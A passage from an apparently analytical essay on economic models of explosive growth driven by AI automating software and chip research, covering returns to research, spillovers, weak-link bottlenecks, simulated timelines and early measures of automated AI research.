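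Errors in the other returns matter much less for the 13 percent figure. Halving the returns to software research would raise it to 14 percent, and halving the returns to general research would put it at just under 14 percent.

With full software automation, the outcome depends more on the returns to software research. Lowering hardware returns to 1 reduces the sum only from 1.33 to 1.13, so growth is still explosive. But if the returns to software research were 0.5, the sum would be 0.83 and growth would settle down. Explosive growth requires software returns of at least 0.67, which is lower than most estimates but higher than the 0.37 implied by progress in small training runs.

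### Adding direct spillovers

Adding direct spillovers to the model can either lower or raise the threshold, depending on whether economists also re-estimate diminishing returns (β).

Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in software and hardware research and none elsewhere. If AI labour grows one percentage point faster, let s and h be the resulting increases in the growth rates of software and hardware. With direct spillovers,

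s = f × r_S + (φ_S / β_S) × h

h = f × r_H + (φ_H / β_H) × s

Growth explodes if s + h is greater than 1. With the illustrative spillovers of 0.2 into software and 0.1 into hardware, and the original βs of 1 and 0.2, the equations are

s = f + 0.2 × h

h = 5 × f + 0.5 × s

Substituting the second equation into the first gives s = 2 × f + 0.1 × s, so s = 2.22 × f and h = 6.11 × f. Their sum is 8.33 × f, and the threshold falls from 17 to 12 percent.

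This calculation counts the spillovers twice. The re-estimated βs of 1.07 and 0.50 give returns of 0.94 for software and 2.01 for hardware, and the equations become

s = 0.94 × f + 0.19 × h

h = 2.01 × f + 0.20 × s

Their solution is s = 1.37 × f and h = 2.29 × f. The sum is now 3.65 × f, so the threshold is about 27 percent.

The threshold rises because the spillovers explain part of hardware's past growth. Chip researchers' own work therefore explains less of it, so AI systems that take over their tasks would also contribute less to growth. The table shows the same calculation for other combinations of sectors.

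| Assumptions | All four | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| Hardware r of 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Spillovers, original βs | 10% | 12% | 15% | 60% |
| Spillovers, new βs | 19% | 27% | 40% | 86% |

Re-estimating the βs doubles the threshold for hardware research alone, from 20 to 40 percent. For software research alone, the threshold falls below 100 percent, because faster software progress now helps chip designers even when people do all the hardware research. The sum for full software automation and 5 percent automation elsewhere therefore hardly changes, going from 1.33 in the original model to 1.37 with spillovers and re-estimated βs.

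The 27 percent threshold uses a hardware β based on recent software growth. The threshold falls to 15 percent with the β of about 0.25 calculated earlier for the decades before language models. To choose between these figures, economists would need to know how much software helped chip designers in the past.

### Land and other fixed factors

So far, the economy can make more of everything except people. Production also needs things that nobody can make more of, such as land. The 2025 version of the model gives the condition in a form that can allow for such a fixed factor:

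f_Y × labour share / (1 − capital share) + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − capital share) > 1

If land earned 10 percent of income, capital 40 percent and labour 50 percent, the goods term would fall from f_Y to 0.83 × f_Y. The threshold for automating everything equally would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent, because most of the sum comes from hardware research.

A fixed factor such as land matters more if AI takes over goods production but not research. If production required no land, an economy that had automated all goods production could double its output by doubling its AI labour and capital. It could keep growing at a steady rate by reinvesting, even with no technological progress. If production does require land, doubling everything else would less than double output, and growth from reinvestment alone would fade.

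Chip production could have fixed factors too, such as sites with enough electricity. If 1 percent more spending provided only 0.5 percent more chips, the threshold for automating everything equally would rise from 13 to 15 percent with hardware returns of 5, and from 28 to 36 percent with hardware returns of 1. The increase is larger in the second case because an explosion depends more on buying additional chips when hardware research is less productive.

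If nobody could install new chips, only software could improve AI labour, and the condition would become f_S × r_S > 1. With full automation, this is the one-sector condition r > 1.

### How close is 13 percent?

Davidson and colleagues themselves raised the objection in 2025 that 13 percent seems too low, since machines have already taken over much more than that share of the work people once did. They asked why automating agriculture hadn't caused an explosion, given that tractors produce more food, which supports more people, who can design better tractors. One of their answers is that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows much more slowly in software and hardware than in the rest of the economy. They also suggested that agriculture may have put the world on the path to an explosion that hasn't arrived yet, and acknowledged that the model leaves out bottlenecks.

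In the model's Cobb-Douglas equation, the automated share f is the fraction of its total labour bill that a cost-minimising employer spends on AI. This is narrower than the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, so an automated share of 13 percent in goods production would mean spending almost $8 trillion a year on AI labour. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, or 0.3 percent of that labour income, and used many of the chips for research and training.

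Growth data also suggest that AI does only a small share of the tasks in goods production. Software efficiency has been growing about 110 percent a year and new compute about 92 percent, so AI labour may be growing about 200 percent a year. If AI already did 1 percent of the tasks, the model implies that it would add 0.6 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.2 percentage points to annual output growth. No increase that large has appeared in the data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

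The automated share is probably much higher in software research than in hardware research, because software companies have given AI a growing part of the work. Economists could measure the software share as AI's share of the research labour bill if laboratories published the figures. For hardware research, which has the largest weight in the condition, they would need figures from chip designers, equipment makers and chip factories. Even if AI did a high share of the design research, the hardware total could still be low if people continued to do most of the manufacturing research.

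## Predicted rates of software and hardware progress

Software efficiency now grows about three times as fast as hardware quality. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, hardware would grow faster than software if people did all the research and the number of researchers grew slowly. If that number grew 1 percent a year in every sector, software would grow 1 percent a year in the long run, hardware 5 percent and general productivity about 0.3 percent. Each rate is the sector's returns to research multiplied by the growth rate of its number of researchers.

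Software is progressing faster than hardware today because its research effort has grown faster, by about 110 percent a year in the model, compared with 7.4 percent for hardware. The next table shows what would happen if this growth suddenly slowed to 1 percent a year in both sectors, with λ equal to 1 and no spillovers.

| Years after the slowdown | Software growth | Hardware growth |
|---|---|---|
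| 0 | 110% | 37% |
| 1 | 53% | 35% |
| 2 | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 31% |
| 5 | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| Long run | 1% | 5% |

Hardware progress would become faster than software progress after a little over two years. It would slow gradually because each improvement in chips makes the next one only slightly harder, so after ten years it would still be far above its long-run rate.

Hiring will have to slow at some point. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, assumes that about 50,000 people do AI research and that the world has 3.6 billion workers. If the number of AI researchers grew 110 percent a year, every worker would be an AI researcher in about ten years.

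*GATE* measures research effort in dollars, and the money would run out even sooner. With its default parameters, spending on software research must grow about fivefold a year to keep software improving at the model's starting rate of 70 percent. Starting from $5 billion, that spending would exceed the world's current output in a little over six years. Hardware research needs only about 16 percent more money each year to keep chips improving at their starting rate of 27.5 percent.

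Direct spillovers would narrow the long-run gap between the two sectors. In the next table, the number of researchers again grows by 1 percent a year, and diminishing returns are re-estimated to fit past growth.

| Spillover into software | Spillover into hardware | Software growth | Hardware growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

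The two technologies grow at almost the same rate when the spillover into software is set to its largest value, the one implied by compute's share of research costs. Hardware's predicted lead therefore depends on chip researchers having made their past progress with little help from software.

### Simulated dates for an explosion

Davidson and colleagues also simulate partial automation, in which AI's share of tasks jumps once at the start and then stays fixed. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinite output, and the sum that must exceed 1 for explosive growth.

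| Tasks done by AI | Sum | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |

The paper's main text swaps the dates for 15 and 20 percent, but the caption of its figure has them the right way round.

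Full software automation produces the earliest explosion even though its sum is lower than with 20 percent automation everywhere. The 20 percent case depends mainly on hardware research, and software responds much faster than hardware.

If AI does all the software research, and λ and β are both 1, software's growth rate is proportional to compute. Suppose software starts at its current growth rate and compute grows only as fast as hardware quality does now, 37 percent a year. After six years, software's growth rate would be nine times as high, at about 1,000 percent a year, and software would be roughly 40 billion times as efficient. There would be so much AI labour that if AI did just 5 percent of the tasks in hardware research, the research effort there would almost quadruple.

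If people still do 20 percent of the software research, the growth rate of software efficiency falls by 13 percent each time efficiency doubles, unless compute or the number of researchers grows. This slowdown is why the last fifth of the tasks makes a difference of ten years.

#### What the dates assume

The simulations assume that the economy invests 41 percent of its output in ordinary capital and 25 percent in compute, or about two-thirds in total. *GATE* puts the world's actual saving rate at around 27 percent. The investment rates affect how quickly capital and compute build up, and so how soon any growth explosion arrives, but not whether one occurs.

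Actual spending on compute is far below 25 percent of output. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five companies driving investment in AI infrastructure raised their capital spending from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 0.7 percent of world output ($110 trillion). If their spending kept growing at the same rate and output stayed constant, it would take another nine years to reach 25 percent, by which time the fastest simulated explosion would already be over.

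The model also keeps the share of people and AI labour in each sector fixed. Research sectors therefore can't keep drawing workers from the rest of the economy, as software research has done so far, and society can't move AI labour into hardware research when it becomes more valuable there. Both of these shifts could make an explosion happen sooner.

The single jump in automation could make the dates too early or too late. Companies need time to hand work over to AI, which would delay the acceleration. But AI would probably also learn to do more tasks as it improved, whereas the simulations leave 20 percent of software research to people for 16 years, however good AI becomes. An appendix to the paper contains a variant with slower growth. The dates are most useful for comparing the four cases, since all four share these assumptions.

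### Why better hardware takes longer to help

A better algorithm can run on every chip that already exists, but a better chip design improves only the chips that companies buy from then on. *GATE* builds this difference into its equation for effective compute:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software − rate at which old chips drop out + new chips as a share of the stock

Better hardware enters only through the last term. *GATE* assumes that 30 percent of chips fail or become obsolete each year. If companies bought just enough chips to replace them, and a new design suddenly doubled performance per dollar, the world's total compute would take 2.3 years to get halfway to its new level.

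The delay is much shorter when companies are expanding quickly. The stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. At that rate, most of the stock is always less than a year old, and half the gain arrives in less than six months. Hardware progress would therefore take longer to have an effect if the investment boom ended.

New factories take longer still. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which found that it took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to get from the start of construction to production. The model represents such obstacles as a cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. These are the costs implied by its default parameters:

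| Chips added per year, relative to the existing stock | Average cost per chip, relative to very slow expansion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 3.8× |
| 100% | 10× |
| 150% | 21× |

These costs look too high for recent years. Growing 3.3-fold a year requires adding about 150 percent of the stock, after allowing for chips that drop out, yet performance per dollar has kept rising. One likely reason is that AI chips were a small part of the semiconductor industry and could be made with capacity that had served other customers. Costs could rise more steeply once AI companies have to rely mostly on new factories.

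### Models in which automation follows compute

In *GATE*, unlike in the simulations by Davidson and colleagues, AI's share of the work rises as AI improves. This idea comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, which tried to predict how quickly AI would transform the economy. In that framework, AI systems trained with more effective compute can do more tasks. The "FLOP gap" is the distance between the effective compute at which AI starts to affect the economy significantly and the amount at which it can do everything. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson had already estimated the returns to hardware research at about 5.2, using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022.

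*GATE* assumes by default that AI could do all tasks after a training run of about 10^36.5 operations of effective compute, and that the FLOP gap is a factor of almost a million. It also lets developers make up for some training by running a model for longer on each task. If the compute in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, AI would start taking over new tasks around the beginning of 2027 and be able to do every task about five years later.

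The first date already looks too late for software research, where AI does a growing part of the work. The second is very uncertain, because *GATE* gives a plausible range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations, and each factor of ten moves the date by about ten months.

The full model produces faster growth than these trends would, because it assumes that a planner chooses the investment that is best for consumers in the long run. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is more than 100 times what buyers spent on AI chips that year. World output in the model grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by 23 percent in 2027, a prediction that Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

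To make the model more realistic, they added investor uncertainty, workers who can't change jobs, and companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. But even with investor uncertainty and companies' limited gains from research included, initial AI investment in the model was about 15 percent of world output. Because the model's growth rates depend on such investment, they are better evidence of what very heavy spending could achieve than of what will happen in the next few years.

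*GATE* does not allow a rapid software explosion without enormous economic growth. Its research input is money, so better AI speeds up software research only by raising output, which pays for more research. With the default parameters, doubling research spending raises the pace of software or hardware progress by only 10 percent. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, better software directly increases the number of AI researchers.

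### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides hardware into chip technology (research and design) and chip production (building and running factories). With software, these make three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The table shows the main delay in each loop and Forethought's estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate if AI did all the work in that loop.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone |
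|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% |

The most powerful loops are therefore also the slowest. Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the same order, ending with chip production, which needs capable robots.

The estimate for chip technology starts with returns of about 5. Forethought lowers this to 3 because only about 60 percent of the inputs to chip research are human thinking. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips allow developers to train more capable AI as well as run more copies. Finally, it lowers the figure to about 4 because ideas will get harder to find. This is well above the threshold of 1, but the doubling is a rough guess, and without it the result would be closer to 2.

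The argument for chip production does not depend on research data. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many of each they can build. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless scarce materials limit it.

Forethought adds the returns of the loops together, much as the condition for explosive growth adds up its terms. It estimates a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology combined would accelerate, and a 90 percent chance for all three loops together. If the loops' chances were independent, the probability that at least one loop was strong enough would be 83 percent for the first two and 97 percent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the loops share some uncertainties. For example, if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three are weaker. The estimates leave out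 regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Forethought considers three paths fairly plausible, including a gradual one and a bumpy one. In the gradual path, software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate progress, which begins to speed up only after AI and robots take over chip production. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy path, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 before its progress slows, and hardware later drives a slower acceleration.

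#### How much room is left

Whether the bumpy path is realistic depends on how much software can improve. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times as efficient, based on a comparison with how efficiently people learn and a guess about how far AI could surpass that. Chip technology could improve about a millionfold, and chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth.

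By default, *GATE* limits software improvement to 10,000-fold and hardware improvement to 100,000-fold. Progress slows long before a technology reaches its limit. For example, when software is 100 times as efficient as at the start, which is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, it improves half as fast as it would without the limit.

These limits matter for the six-year explosion. In the earlier calculation, where software's growth rate rises with compute, software becomes 10,000 times as efficient in less than four years. If software stopped improving there, the other sectors would contribute only 0.33 to the sum in the condition for explosive growth, and growth would settle down. With Forethought's limit, software could keep improving for a little over six years.

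An explosion that relies mainly on hardware is less sensitive to the limit on software. With 20 percent automation everywhere, the sum would be 1.31 even after software had stopped improving. With 15 percent, it would fall to 0.98, just below the threshold.

### How short can each loop become?

As AI improves, it may also shorten the delays. Ord describes a simple model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI does all the work behind Moore's law. Each doubling of chip speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and chips become infinitely fast after four years.

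Now suppose that designing and making a new generation of chips always takes at least six months. The third doubling and every later one then take six months each, so progress is still very fast but settles into a steady exponential rate. Chips become about 1,000 times as fast after seven years instead of just under four.

The shortest possible time for one research loop differs greatly between kinds of research. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around an AI model, through months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the current way of printing chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advance.

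Ord thinks it plausible that growth will pass through several phases. It would start at its present, roughly exponential rate, then accelerate as AI shortens each loop. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as the technology approaches its limits. A model of explosive growth could describe the second phase well and still be wrong about the later ones. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take, to show which phase AI is in.

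In six years, developers could complete 24 three-month training cycles but only about three chip projects of 22 months each, the time OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was expected to take. Unless chip projects become much shorter, hardware researchers would have few chances to build on AI improvements during the fastest simulated explosion.

#### Limits on research in parallel

The simulations also assume that more research effort always speeds up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, instead caps the amount of research effort that can be useful at one time.

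Research effort above the ceiling has no effect. The ceiling rises with better tools, such as accurate simulators that let engineers test many ideas at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

The effect on an explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the earlier example of fully automated software research on fixed compute, with λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but only 1.74 times as much useful effort is needed to keep the growth rate constant.

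- If the ceiling at least doubles each time, it never gets in the way, and the growth rate rises by 15 percent with each doubling of software.
- If the ceiling rises 1.85-fold, the growth rate rises by only 6 percent, and the explosion comes later.
- If the ceiling rises 1.74-fold, software grows at a constant rate and never explodes.

Estimates of the returns to research can't distinguish between these cases, because in the past researchers were probably scarce enough that the ceiling rarely mattered. Returns above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion on fixed compute, though returns below 1 would still rule one out.

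Part of the ceiling comes from experiments. A training run consists of many steps that have to happen in order, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each run. Trammell notes that faster chips would. Measures of hardware quality can miss this spillover from hardware because they are based on computation per dollar, not on how quickly a chip finishes a sequence of steps. Two cheap, slow chips may supply as much computation as one fast chip and still leave researchers waiting twice as long for a result.

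A million AI researchers also have to coordinate, by avoiding repeated work, learning from each other's results and combining their findings. Some of this should be easier for AI systems than for people, because they can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over research, but the ceiling would still have to keep rising after that.

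AI could also speed up research without more parallel work. Later systems may be better at choosing which ideas to pursue, and developers may learn to make copies of a system think in more varied ways than today's nearly identical copies do. Trammell therefore treats the ceiling as another quantity to measure and still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how many AI agents can usefully work on the same research problem at once. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show the team size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise.

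## Bottlenecks from work that AI cannot do

The conditions for explosive growth described so far assume that more AI labour always adds to research effort, even when people still do most of the tasks. The main objection is that the remaining human tasks would cap research effort. Better software and chips would still supply more AI labour, but beyond some point the extra labour would add almost nothing to research.

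### When one task holds up another

As with verification in chip design, speeding up half of a project can at most double its overall speed. If coding and laboratory tests take two weeks each and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 2.2 weeks instead of four, so it is 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well one task can make up for another, as it did for research labour and compute. Amdahl's law corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The table shows the speed of the whole project when one of two equally important tasks gets faster.

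| Speed of one task | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| × 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Infinite | 1.0 | 1.35 | 2.0 | infinite |

Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas equation for research effort, which corresponds to σ = 1. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, and economists call the slow tasks "weak links".

### Weak links in the whole economy

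Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, the paper's preferred value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. The paper puts the cognitive work that people do at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19 percent at the same σ (the paper gives 18).

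The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it understates the eventual gains. If the office workers whom AI replaced moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there, those tasks would get 50 percent more input. Total output would then rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.19, a gain of 78 percent, which is still far from explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of later productivity growth would have disappeared. This suggests that better machines for old tasks contribute little by themselves. The result relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each task machines were doing in each period. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, Jones and Tonetti's lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people drops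 from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

#### Two simulated futures

In one model of future growth, AI takes over more tasks as machines improve. In one version, machines improve as they have in US business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. Whether AI will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no visible difference for about 75 years.

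In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is above 6 percent by 2030 and close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

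The computer version is a useful comparison for the model by Davidson and colleagues because both have high returns to research. One percent more research effort eventually makes machines about 3.3 percent better in the computer version, compared with 5 percent for hardware in the Davidson model. The computer version is well past the threshold for explosive growth, yet weak links delay the explosion by decades.

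However, Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy. Their model therefore excludes the case where Davidson and colleagues find the fastest explosion, in which AI takes over software research while people still do most other work. The dates also depend on how soon AI learns new tasks. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040, but expects automation much sooner and so predicts at least 30 percent.

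### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the argument to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Machines of all kinds, from computers to microscopes, account for about a third of research spending in the examples, and σ is 0.5. If machines become infinitely productive and people keep a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now, the pace of progress rises at first by a factor of

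(1 / (ρ × (1 − s)))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where s is the machines' share of spending. The exponent is larger than in the formula for the whole economy because the laboratory can move the money it saves on automated tasks to the tasks that remain.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44× |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25× |
| That, plus 25% of what people do now | 4× |
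| That, plus 50% of what people do now | 9× |
| That, plus 90% of what people do now | 225× |

However capable AI is, it must take over about half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold speed-up. If it does 80 percent of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. So how many tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does a few of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) similarly concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

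Benjamin Jones adds that the economy would "average down" a second time. If AI sped up drug design tenfold but barely sped up construction research, the slow fields would hold back growth in living standards.

As evidence that σ is as low as 0.5, Jones cites an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that compared research teams in hundreds of fields and found about that value in the median field. But the study measured how people combine with other people, and AI may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that computers now take a minute to invert matrices that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

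That second argument is weaker than it looks, because slow progress after a huge gain on one task can mean either that the other tasks are bottlenecks or that the task was a small part of the work. If inverting matrices were 1 percent of economic research and σ were 1, a trillionfold improvement in that task would speed up the field by only 32 percent.

### What happens to AI's weight

When σ is below 1, the automated share f no longer shows how much AI labour adds to research effort. The explosion condition needs AI's weight in effective labour, which is the percentage rise in effort from 1 percent more AI labour. If AI labour and people each spread evenly over their own tasks,

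AI's weight / people's weight = (f / (1 − f))^(1/σ) × (people / AI labour)^((1 − σ)/σ)

If σ is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks, equal amounts of AI and human labour make the right-hand side 1 and AI's weight 0.5. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the right-hand side is 1/10 and AI's weight falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. If AI did half the tasks in both software and hardware research, this increase in AI labour would lower the sum in the explosion condition from 6 × 0.5 = 3 to 6 × 1/11 ≈ 0.55, which is below the threshold.

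Direct spillovers would continue even if AI could not do some of the work, since better chips also help human software researchers. But if past growth was balanced, direct spillovers alone are too weak to cause an explosion.

#### Can automation keep up?

Davidson and colleagues reply in their paper's fourth corollary that growth still explodes if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to keep its weight from falling. In the example, f / (1 − f) must rise from 1 to the square root of 10, or 3.16, which means automating 76 percent of the tasks instead of 50. The next table continues the calculation. Its last column uses a weight of one sixth, the threshold when AI works only in software and hardware research.

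| AI labour relative to human labour | Tasks AI must do for a weight of 0.5 | Tasks AI must do for a weight of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 76% | 59% |
| 100 | 91% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In an explosion, AI labour grows to infinity, so AI must eventually do all the work. The thresholds for AI's weight are low, at 13 and 17 percent, but when σ is below 1, AI can keep that much weight only by moving towards full automation.

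This requires the ratio f / (1 − f) to grow at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of AI labour relative to people. Recent trends in software and compute suggest that AI labour grows about 7.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 200 percent. If σ is 0.5, the ratio must then grow at a continuous rate of 100 percent, or about 2.7-fold a year. If AI starts by doing half the tasks, it would have to do 73 percent after one year, 88 percent after two and 95 percent after three.

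Growth can explode with slower automation than this, because each task AI takes over also frees people to work on the rest. If σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks left to people falls by 0.1 percent for every 1 percent increase in AI labour, the same equation implies that research effort eventually rises by 0.2 percent, as in the Cobb-Douglas model with an automated share of 20 percent. A tenfold increase in AI labour would then have to cut people's share of tasks by only about a fifth, for example from 50 to 40 percent.

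At either pace of automation, research effort has a limit if some tasks can never be automated. If 5 percent of research tasks always needed people, research effort could never exceed 400 times what those people would achieve without AI, or about 72 times with a σ of 0.3. Either limit would rule out explosive growth in the strict sense, but software research at even a tenth of those speeds would be unlike anything the industry has seen. A permanent bottleneck would therefore limit how far research accelerates, but would not necessarily prevent an acceleration.

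Chan and colleagues cite this result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They also note that nobody has good data on which tasks those are or how much they would limit progress.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly, without first working out σ or the share of tasks that AI does. Their rule is that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 percent better software made AI 2 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raised research effort by 0.3 percent, those two links together would have a strength of 0.6. Multiplying by the returns to research gives the condition for software progress to keep accelerating with no added people or compute:

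returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The returns to research in the model are set at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

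The missing number is how much one more index point adds to research effort. Given the other two values, the condition holds if a point adds at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition holds only if switching to the newer model made the company's research at least about 15 percent more productive.

The estimate of the actual effect starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

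#### Why the 9 percent could be wrong

Engineers reported the fourfold gain in a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a broader survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point.

Research also needs compute for experiments, so research effort grows by less than engineers' output. If labour is a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises effort by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

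The average may also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had added 3 percent each and the last eight 15 percent each, the average would still be about 9 percent, but the loop would already be near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. If returns to research were 2.1, the highest of the earlier estimates for software, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would be enough for acceleration. If returns were 0.83, the threshold would rise to about 19 percent. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as the same proportional increase in training compute, which may not hold if algorithms help large training runs more than small ones.

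Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method that uses spending instead of surveys. Older estimates imply that one more point on the index is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. Even at 30 percent, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for one point to add 15 percent to total research effort.

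Even a loop above the threshold might speed up only part of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that skill at tasks with easily checked results could be enough to keep algorithmic progress accelerating while progress on messier work stayed slow.

### What the measures of automated research show

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their systems do. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

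OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI had by then reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

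Other measures compare AI with people. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

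The PaperBench benchmark tests how well AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, using 8,316 separately graded tasks. Benjamin Jones reports that the best system in 2025 could do 21 percent of the work.

#### Why a success rate is not the automated share

None of these percentages can be used directly in the explosion condition. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks to find the share of tasks that AI can do reliably and more cheaply than people, and treating that as the automated share. A success rate alone doesn't measure this share, because an agent that succeeds half the time may need a person to check everything it does. If a project has five steps and an agent has an independent 50 percent chance of completing each one, it will finish the project alone about 3 percent of the time.

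Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, make a related point about jobs whose tasks depend on one another. Automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating the next, and workers spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, so an average over tasks can't capture these effects.

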